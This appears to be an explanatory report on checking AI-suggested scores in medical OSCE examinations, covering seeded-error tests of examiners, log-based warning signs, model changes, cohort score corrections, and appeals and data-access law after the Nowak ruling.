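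Some disagreements have no clear answer. *Evaluating AI Grading on Real-World Handwritten College Mathematics* (2026) reports that human graders disagreed especially on borderline and unconventional answers. The software may also be less accurate on such answers. On one of the two computer-science examinations in *Where LLM Graders Succeed and Break* (2026), the AI's error was largest where human graders disagreed most (correlation 0.57), but the other examination did not show this pattern. A team should count such items as arguable instead of "right" or "wrong", and report d and f with and without them.

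A baseline from examiners who saw no suggestions also helps. *Large Scale AI Grading of Handwritten Physics Assessments* recommends a second, independent human grading of a representative subset, to compare differences between humans with differences between the AI and humans. In an OSCE, the team could switch off suggestions for a random set of recordings. If blind second examiners then dispute, say, 4% of the marks whether or not the first examiner had suggestions, the suggestions have probably not made the marking worse.

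### Seeded errors

Blind scoring finds only the errors the software happens to make. If the software is wrong on 1% of items, a sample of 800 will contain about eight wrong suggestions, too few to estimate reliably how often examiners catch them. Seeded errors, which are wrong suggestions the team inserts on purpose, solve this because the team knows the right answers and can choose how many errors to include.

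Deliberately false suggestions belong in training or in shadow material, meaning recordings that examiners mark as if they counted but whose scores never reach a candidate. They should never appear when an examiner is marking a candidate's reported score. If the examiner missed one, the school would have deliberately given a candidate a wrong mark. Correcting the item score afterwards would not fully undo the harm, since the false suggestion might already have influenced the examiner's global rating.

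If the examiners catch 16 of 20 seeded errors, the detection rate is 80%, but the 95% interval runs from roughly 58% to 92%, so they could be missing anywhere from two errors in five to one in 12. With 80 of 100 caught, the interval narrows to roughly 71% to 87%. A school is unlikely to show any one examiner 100 seeded errors, so it should use the results to judge the group rather than to rank individuals on 20 errors each.

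The type of error in the test matters as much as the number. In the experiment by Beck and colleagues, online workers caught most typing errors but missed most misapplied rules, so a test full of obvious errors would make the examiners look more careful than they are. The team should copy the software mistakes it has found through blind scoring, such as missing a question, giving credit for a vague answer, or linking a real question to the wrong item. The test should include suggestions that are too harsh as well as too generous.

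The remaining suggestions in the test should be correct, but some should look doubtful. Otherwise, an examiner could do well by rejecting anything unusual, and the team would learn nothing about f.

If seeded errors are as rare as real ones, testing takes a long time. At one wrong suggestion in 20, an examiner has to mark 20 ten-minute recordings to encounter 20 errors. Packing the errors more densely saves time, but examiners will notice that the software has got worse and will check it more closely than usual. They may also be more careful because they know it is a test. The result is therefore better read as an upper limit on how well they do in ordinary marking. It is fair to tell examiners that some recordings contain seeded errors, but not which ones.

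### Warning signs and their innocent explanations

The log also contains signs that examiners may not be judging. These signs take very little work to calculate, so they are a good way to choose what to second-score, but none of them proves that anyone did anything wrong. A sign is also useful only if it is selective. The system that AlGhamdi tested flagged 46 of 60 papers for review, mostly because their totals were within two marks of a grade boundary, so a reviewer would still have to read most of the papers.

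An examiner who accepts a suggestion four seconds after it appears cannot have listened to a 12-second clip in that time. But they may have read the transcript, or watched the whole recording first and then entered all 20 scores in a minute. At a live station, they may remember what happened. Fast acceptance is worrying when the station was recorded, the suggestion was shown first, and the log contains no playback and no earlier score by the examiner.

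The team can test whether skipping the evidence clip matters by second-scoring 200 accepted suggestions where the examiner opened the clip and 200 where the examiner didn't. If the error rates are about the same, the examiners who skipped the clip probably had another way of knowing whether the score was right. If 2% of the first group and 9% of the second are wrong, skipping the clip is probably leading examiners to accept wrong scores.

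An examiner who only ever lowers suggested scores could be harsh, but could equally be right to correct software that scores too generously. Yokose and colleagues found that ChatGPT-4 scored students higher than physicians did in four of six areas: physical examination, patient notes, clinical reasoning and management. *Large Scale AI Grading of Handwritten Physics Assessments* found that the AI gave partial credit more readily than human examiners did. Six of AlGhamdi's seven overrides lowered the grade, five of them on answers that used the right keywords without explaining the idea.

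One-sided overrides are more worrying when the software's errors go both ways. Suppose blind scoring shows that the software gave 30 undeserved credits and missed 30 deserved ones, and the examiners corrected 27 of the undeserved credits but only three of the missed ones. The examiners are checking the passages that the software highlights but not looking for what it missed, so candidates who did more than it detected lose marks they earned.

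**Rates may fall through the day** because examiners get tired or come to trust the software. The candidates may also differ, for example if the school puts resitting students in the morning session. Homer and Ababei cite earlier research showing that examiners' standards drift over time and shift with the performances they have just seen, so some change would occur without any software.

The software's scoring may also change during the day. *Impacts of Histories and Models on LLM Grading* (2026) found that earlier interactions affected how a model graded later work, and recommends a separate session for each submission. If a school's program keeps earlier candidates in the model's context, its suggestions at 4 p.m. may follow a different standard from those at 9 a.m. To check for this, a second examiner should score the morning and afternoon recordings in random order, so that the examiner's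 own fatigue doesn't produce the same trend.

**Differences between examiners.** Chance alone produces sizeable differences in override rates. An examiner who makes 640 decisions with an expected override rate of 5% will usually override between 21 and 43 scores, or 3.3% to 6.7%. Clustered errors widen this range.

Examiners also differ in how strict they are, with or without AI. In *Teachers' leniency*, Dagorn, Parkes and Prati (2026) had more than 1,600 French secondary-school teachers evaluate the same invented student transcripts. After allowing for differences between the transcripts, they found that teachers' leniency accounted for about 40% of the remaining variation in grades. A strict examiner using generous software will override it often, while a lenient one will rarely do so. Such differences in strictness are a problem for candidates, but they are separate from automation bias.

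Some apparent differences between examiners come from the candidates. In *Evaluating Large Language Model–Based Automated Scoring*, ten faculty raters each scored eight to ten students, and the raters' median scores ranged from 87.2 to 95.0. But the AI's medians for the same groups of students ranged from 89.0 to 94.0, which suggests that some raters had stronger students. Comparing examiners fairly requires having several of them score the same recordings.

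**Differences between candidate groups.** A higher override rate for candidates with a particular accent may mean that examiners treat them differently, or that the software transcribes their speech wrongly and examiners are correcting the resulting scores. Faculty in the same study noticed that speech recognition made errors mainly on medical terms and rapid speech. Those students could repeat themselves until the virtual patient understood, but candidates can't do this if their recordings are transcribed later.

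Examiners who are equally vigilant with two groups of candidates can still leave more wrong scores in one of them. Suppose the software makes 1,000 suggestions for each group, with 50 wrong for the first and 150 for the second. If examiners catch 80% of the errors in both, ten remain in the first group and 30 in the second. The override rates, excluding changes to correct suggestions, are 4% and 12%, so a board might think the second group was getting extra protection. The team should compare the proportion of final scores that are wrong in each group, because this is what matters to the candidates. To do so, it will usually need to second-score extra recordings from smaller groups.

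A school that changes its model could see its override rate rise sharply without any change in its examiners, because some models mark much more harshly than others. In *Iterated creation, grading, and revision of data science projects by language models* (2026), seven models marked student projects out of 100. All seven were harsher on average than the teaching assistants, by amounts ranging from 6.3 points for Haiku 4.5 to 48.1 for GPT-6 Sol.

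The least harsh model, Haiku 4.5, had the lowest correlation with the teaching assistants' marks, at 0.46, and marked only 50 of the 56 projects. Opus 5.5 had the highest correlation, at 0.74, although it was 41.2 points too harsh. After an update, examiners might therefore override fewer scores because the average looks right, even though the software has become worse at telling stronger candidates from weaker ones.

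To detect changes that the supplier has not announced, the team can have the software rescore a fixed set of recordings every week. The team first needs to know how much the scores vary when the software has not changed. When AlGhamdi had the same model grade 15 papers twice, a week apart, the totals differed by an average of 0.78 marks out of 20 and by at most two marks.

An automatic alarm based on these signs should lead to a human check, not to a verdict on the examiner. Rogers and colleagues' own system for checking examiners can be wrong, so they want its output to stay advisory. They also want it to raise few false alarms and to be validated separately for each scenario.

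### Retrain, change the rubric or withdraw the suggestion

The right response depends on whether the examiners, the scoring rule or the software is mainly at fault. A low detection rate alone doesn't show which, since examiners may miss errors because they aren't checking or because the rule is unclear.

| Finding | Response |
|---|---|
| Examiners miss seeded errors that breach a clear rule | Retrain them on that type of error, then retest with new recordings |
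| One examiner looks unusual in the log | Second-score more of that examiner's recordings before doing anything else |
| Blind examiners often disagree with each other about an item | Rewrite the item, and show no suggestion for it until it has passed a new test |
| Examiners often change right suggestions in the same way | Check whether they are applying an old or ambiguous version of the rule, then correct the guidance or retrain |
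| The software is often wrong on one item or for one group | Withdraw the suggestion for every candidate on that item |
| Results shift after an update | Return to the old version or switch off suggestions until the new one passes |

Retraining should use the examiners' own missed errors, with the recording and the scoring rule side by side. A general lecture on automation bias is unlikely to be enough, since wrong suggestions misled even the physicians who had taken a 20-hour course in AI literacy. If retrained examiners do no better on new seeded errors, the team should change the marking procedure, for instance by having examiners score before they see the AI's suggestion.

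The evidence for rewriting the rubric is somewhat better, since clearer guidance was associated with fewer reversals in FeedbackWriter and smaller gaps between examiners at PLAB 2. But Homer and Ababei found that the station explained only 1.5% of the variation in those gaps, so even excellent guidance will leave most of the differences in place.

Staff can use the log to decide where to start rewriting the rubric. A version of the UT Southwestern software includes a review command that summarises the scores and flags outliers and scores that don't fit the rubric. Staff can then edit the rubric, grade the same work again and compare the two runs. Shakur and colleagues warn that rewording a prompt can also shift the scores, so the team should change the rubric and the prompt one at a time.

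Whether to withdraw suggestions depends on how accurately examiners score without them. Suppose examiners get 3% of the scores for an item wrong when they mark it unaided. With suggestions, the careful examiners in the table get about 1% wrong and the careless ones about 8%. The suggestions make the careful examiners more accurate and the careless ones less accurate, even though the software is equally accurate for both. If retraining does not bring the careless examiners' error rate below 3%, the school should switch off the suggestions for that item.

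## Disputed scores, cohort corrections and appeals

The decision log lets a school look for patterns across thousands of scores. A dispute usually starts with one candidate who failed by a mark or two and is sure they asked a particular question, such as whether the patient coughs at night. The school has to find out whether that score was wrong and whether the same fault affected anyone else.

### From the station to the examination board

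The chief examiner normally receives the dispute and chooses a reviewer. In England and Wales, the Office of the Independent Adjudicator (OIA) handles complaints from students who have exhausted their university's own procedures. Its *Bias and the perception of bias* advises universities, wherever possible, not to let anyone directly involved in an assessment decide an appeal against it, which rules out the station examiner. The OIA's *Good Practice Framework Principles* also expects decision-makers to come to each decision afresh. A reviewer who sees "suggested 0, accepted 0" before watching the recording may anchor on those scores.

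The reviewer should therefore watch the whole station and score it without seeing the suggestion, the first examiner's decision or the candidate's letter. The reviewer then reads the letter and the log. If the candidate claims to have asked about the cough at around six minutes, the reviewer can replay that part. If the reviewer and the first examiner still disagree, a third examiner scores the item blind. The chief examiner then takes the scores to the examination board, and only the board should be able to change the result. The candidate should receive the reviewer's reasons and the relevant log entries, since the OIA expects universities to share the information behind a decision unless they can explain why not.

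Scoring the whole station takes longer than checking one item, but it is fairer to the other candidates. Suppose the first examiner missed one thing the candidate did and credited one thing the candidate did not do. The candidate will dispute only the missed item. If the reviewer checks nothing else, the station score rises by a point although the original total was right. The school has to tell candidates in advance whether a review can lower their mark.

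In Texas school tests, a student's score can depend on who asks for a review. Computers score many of the written answers in the state's reading tests, and school districts can request a human rescore. According to KSAT's *STAAR rescoring requests triple after more Texas schools question computer grading* (2026), districts made 64,489 requests in spring 2026, up from 21,620 a year earlier, and the state raised more than 13,300 scores. Of the scores that were raised, 58% had originally been given by computers and 42% by humans, so the disputes involved human scoring too.

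About one request in five succeeded, but districts chose which tests to send in, so this figure doesn't show the error rate across all tests. In KSAT's *Requests to rescore STAAR tests triple statewide* (2026), one district reports that three of its 60 rescored tests reached a higher performance level, while another reports that three of its four gained marks. A district pays $50 for each requested rescore that changes nothing, which discourages speculative requests but favours districts that can more easily afford unsuccessful ones.

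Texas now rescores reading tests that fall within one point of the next performance level, even if nobody requests it. An examination board could similarly arrange a blind re-mark of every candidate near the pass mark before it releases results. The re-mark should include candidates just above the pass mark as well as those just below, because re-marking only those below would leave undeserved passes uncorrected.

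### How accepted errors reach the pass decision

The effect of an accepted error on results depends on which other candidates have the same error. At the station used earlier, the line is 40 + 16 × global rating and the cut score is 72. If the suggested totals are all three points too low, every examiner accepts them and the global ratings stay the same, the cut score also falls by three points, to 69, so no result changes.

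Now suppose examiners accept the harsh totals for half the candidates and correct them for the rest, with the two halves spread evenly over the global ratings. The average total at each rating falls by 1.5, so the line and the cut score also fall by 1.5. In general, if a share p of the candidates lose h points each, with the same even spread, the cut score falls by p × h. Relative to the cut score, those candidates are (1 − p) × h points worse off and everyone else is p × h points better off.

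| Candidates whose total is 3 points too low | New cut score | Their change against the cut score | Other candidates' change |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 69 | 0 | – |
| Half | 70.5 | −1.5 | +1.5 |
| One in ten | 71.7 | −2.7 | +0.3 |

If half the candidates are affected, one who deserved 73 gets 70 and fails the station, while another whose score of 71 is correct passes. The second candidate has no reason to complain, so the school will hear about only one of the two wrong results.

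Errors can be uneven, since software may miss more in stronger performances because there is more to miss. If it takes off one point for each step of the global rating, the line becomes 40 + 15 × global rating and the cut score falls two points to 70. A candidate rated 4 loses four points but is probably still well above the cut score. A candidate rated 1 loses one point, which is less than the fall in the cut score, so harsh suggestions can help the weakest candidates to pass.

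All of this holds only if the global ratings do not change. If every total falls by three and examiners, influenced by the low totals, also lower one global rating in five by a step, the two effects on the cut score roughly cancel. The cut score stays near 72, and every candidate is about three points worse off against it.

One station rarely decides the whole examination, so it matters whether the same candidates lose out repeatedly. Suppose half the candidates are affected at each of 12 stations. A candidate whose examiners accepted the harsh totals at eight stations and corrected them at four is six points worse off overall (8 × 1.5 − 4 × 1.5). If the software scores candidates with one accent too low and examiners always accept its totals, a candidate with that accent is 18 points worse off (12 × 1.5). The board could not detect this from Cronbach's alpha, which might even rise, because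 penalizing the same people at every station makes scores more consistent across stations.

### When a fault comes to light after the results

In 2025, Massachusetts had to correct scores in this way on its state school tests, known as MCAS. According to the Massachusetts Department of Elementary and Secondary Education's *Scoring Student Answers to Constructed-Response Questions and Essays*, a computer gives the first score to essays in grades 3 to 8, and human scorers read 10% of them as a check. Unlike in the accept, modify or reject arrangement, no examiner approved each score, but the correction is still close to what an OSCE might need.

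A teacher in Lowell noticed in mid-July that some pupils' scores did not match their essays. One essay had scored 0 out of 7, and the district's assistant superintendent re-rated it as a 6. The state later said that about 1,400 of 750,000 essays had been wrongly scored and blamed a temporary technical issue, according to *More than 1,000 MCAS essays scored incorrectly due to AI mishap* (2025). The testing contractor rescored the affected essays, and the score distributions of randomly selected batches were checked a second time. The article gives an average of one or two affected pupils in each of 145 districts, but 1,400 essays would be nearly ten per district.

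A teacher who knew the pupils' work reported the problem. If the 10% check had been a random sample of all the essays, about 140 of its 75,000 essays would have been faulty ones. Even if all 140 were obvious mismatches, they would have lowered the overall agreement rate by less than 0.2 percentage points, so anyone watching only that rate would probably have missed the problem.

The Massachusetts Department of Elementary and Secondary Education's *2025 Assessment and Accountability Reporting Schedule* (2025) also gave districts only six days, from 6 to 11 August, to report discrepancies in preliminary results. A medical school should accept reports of a possible software fault at any time, even after the deadline for individual appeals.

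Suppose a medical school learns that one version of its prompt made the software miss a question whenever the candidate asked it indirectly. The school can use the version data in the log to find every score for which that prompt produced the suggestion, say 400. In 260 cases, the examiner scored first and kept that score after seeing the suggestion, so the suggestion did not change the mark. The other 140 need re-marking.

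New examiners then score those 140 from the recordings, with suggestions switched off. Mixing in some recordings that the fault didn't affect helps, because an examiner who expects every score to be too low may give credit that the candidate didn't earn. If the original examiner gave the global rating after seeing the faulty suggestions, the performance needs a new global rating as well.

Staff can easily miss part of a batch. *SAT Glitches Prompt Broader Testing Worries* (Honawar, 2006) describes how the College Board, which runs the SAT admission test in the United States, reported scores that were too low for 4,000 students and too high for 600, then had to admit that its recheck had left out 1,600 answer sheets. Before the examination board confirms any scores, someone should check that the number corrected or cleared equals the number logged from the faulty version.

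The school then refits the regression line for the whole cohort, because the corrected totals and any new global ratings will move the cut score. In the example where half the candidates lost three points, restoring those points raises the cut score from 70.5 to 72. The candidate on 71, whose own score has not changed, now falls below it. In the Oxford study, by contrast, correcting examiners' errors lowered the cut score and one student passed.

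The board therefore needs a rule for candidates who passed only because of the fault. Texas never lowers a score in its annual review. Texas Public Radio's *After rescoring STAAR exams, 11 Texas districts seeing A-F grades improve* (2026) reports that about 27,200 students gained credit after experts accepted more versions of short typed answers, and that the state updated school ratings without waiting for appeals. The state's automated scoring engine had not marked any of these answers. An OSCE board could do much the same by passing anyone who passed on either the original or the corrected results.

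That seems right for a year-end examination, because these candidates did nothing wrong and an advantage of a point or two is small compared with the test's ordinary imprecision. A licensing body also has to think about patients, and after a large fault it might reasonably ask some candidates to repeat a station. The board should adopt its rule, whatever it is, before it knows whom it will affect.

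The school should write to everyone whose score started from the faulty version's suggestion, even if their result stays the same. The letter should explain the fault, give the old and new scores, state that a person marked the performance again, and set a new deadline for appeals. Candidates who are about to resit or have already left the course should hear first. The appeal route that Kubota and colleagues call for at high-stakes stations would depend on traceable logs.

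### What candidates may see

A candidate who wants to challenge a score needs to know how the examiner reached it. European law gives some help because of a case brought by Peter Nowak, a trainee accountant in Ireland who failed the same professional examination four times. After unsuccessfully challenging the result, he asked the accountancy institute for all the personal data it held on him. It sent 17 documents but withheld his examination script, and the Irish data protection authority agreed that examination scripts were not generally personal data.

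The Court of Justice of the European Union held in *Peter Nowak v Data Protection Commissioner* (2017) that a candidate's written answers and the examiner's comments on them are both the candidate's personal data. The comments record an assessment of the candidate and may affect whether the candidate can enter the profession. The ruling applied even if the examiner did not know whose script it was, because the examining institute could match the candidate's number to a name. For the same reason, a school could not avoid the ruling by using candidate codes in its log.

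The case concerned a written examination under an older directive, but its reasoning applies well to an OSCE under the GDPR. A recording of the consultation, a suggested score and the examiner's response to that score all relate to one candidate and help decide that candidate's result. The Court noted that comments can also be the examiner's personal data. A school might therefore disclose a log entry under the examiner's code and withhold the name.

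Data protection law lets candidates see their data but not correct wrong answers afterwards, according to the Court of Justice of the European Union's press summary, *Judgment in Case C-434/16 Peter Nowak v Data Protection Commissioner* (2017). They can ask for a correction if, for instance, the institution mixed up two scripts. The full judgment also allows a correction if comments do not accurately record the examiner's evaluation. A candidate might argue that a bulk-accepted score under an examiner's name is inaccurate in this way, because the examiner never evaluated the item. The argument is plausible, but the court was not asked to decide a case like this.

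The ruling also limits how long institutions may keep these records in identifiable form. The Court saw no need, in principle, to keep answers and comments once the examination procedure has closed and nobody can challenge it. This supports keeping the log until appeals are no longer possible.

The ruling gives candidates no right to the examination questions. A school could probably withhold the simulated patient's script on this ground, especially if it plans to use the station again. It might argue the same for the checklist wording, though a log entry means little to a candidate who can't tell which item it refers to.

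National law can narrow access further. The GDPR lets countries restrict it to protect important public interests or other people's rights, and a copy must not harm the rights of others, such as the actor in the recording. The UK's Data Protection Act 2018 exempts information that candidates themselves record during an examination, which would cover a written note. Candidates can still get access to examiners' comments, but the institution can delay disclosing marks and related information until five months after the request or 40 days after the results, whichever comes first. A video of the station is harder to classify because the school recorded it and the candidate only appears in it.

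### Appeals against an accepted suggestion

British universities generally refuse appeals that only dispute an examiner's academic judgement. The University of Cambridge's *Academic Judgment* describes such judgement as the "professional and scholarly knowledge and expertise" of university staff, and excludes procedure, facts and bias from it. The Office of the Independent Adjudicator (OIA) has the same limit by statute, but it can examine the policies and procedures behind a judgement, as a government answer in Parallel Parliament's *Question to the Department for Education* confirms.

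Much of an OSCE dispute may be open to appeal because it concerns facts rather than academic judgement. A recording can show whether the candidate asked about a cough at night, though whether a mumbled question deserves partial credit is still a matter of judgement. A university that refuses to check the recording because marking is academic judgement is treating a question of fact as a judgement.

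The position is less clear when the disputed part needs judgement and the examiner accepted the software's suggested score. If the examiner scored first and the suggestion matched, the mark is as much an academic judgement as any other. An examiner who opened the evidence and kept the suggested score probably exercised judgement too, even if the suggestion influenced them somewhat.

Bulk acceptance is different because it is hard to identify any expertise that staff applied to the candidate's performance. The university could reply that its staff wrote the scoring form, tested the software and confirmed the results, but those are expert decisions about the examination, not judgements about this candidate. Doyle Clayton, a law firm, advises students that even a harsh mark can count as academic judgement if it was "reached honestly by qualified assessors". If an examiner accepted 200 scores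 with one click, a candidate can fairly question whether a qualified assessor reached theirs. The same facts would strengthen a claim under Article 22 of the GDPR.

*AI and academic misconduct* (2025), from the Office of the Independent Adjudicator (OIA), describes an MBA student's complaint that the feedback on a dissertation was generic and that a detection tool had identified part of the feedback as AI-generated. The university denied using AI. The OIA found it reasonable to trust the marker's account over an unreliable detection tool, and treated the complaint about the feedback's quality as a challenge to academic judgement. Two people had marked the work, and an external examiner had confirmed the quality of the assessment. Because the OIA accepted that a person had done the marking, it did not have to decide what happens when software proposes a mark and a person agrees.

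In an OSCE with AI suggestions, the log would show what the software proposed and what the examiner did next, so nobody would need a detection tool. The log could help either side in an appeal. An examiner could not credibly claim to have considered every item carefully if it showed 200 acceptances in the same second.

The safest response to such an appeal is to have a person mark the performance properly. In the Office of the Independent Adjudicator's *Free speech* (2026), a student alleged that political bias had influenced the marking. The university asked another academic with relevant expertise to review the work, who found the mark reasonable. The OIA called this good practice and accepted that the remaining complaint was a challenge to academic judgement. It isn't clear whether this reviewer worked blind, but the reviewer of a disputed AI suggestion should.

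A re-mark can also change a score substantially. After a marking boycott, the Office of the Independent Adjudicator (OIA) asked a university to re-mark a student's dissertation, but did not judge the work itself. The OIA quotes the student as saying that the mark rose from 57 to 72, a first.

The Office of the Independent Adjudicator says universities have to set out the grounds on which students can appeal. A medical school that uses suggested scores could add the explicit ground that no examiner assessed the performance before the score became final. Few schools will want to draw attention to that possibility, but without such a ground a candidate may have to argue about the meaning of academic judgement before anyone replays the recording. More of these arguments seem likely, because universities in a British trial of AI marking found it harder than expected to keep human oversight wherever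 AI marked students' work, as the trial required, according to Times Higher Education's *Retaining human oversight of AI marking ‘complex’, trial finds* (2026).
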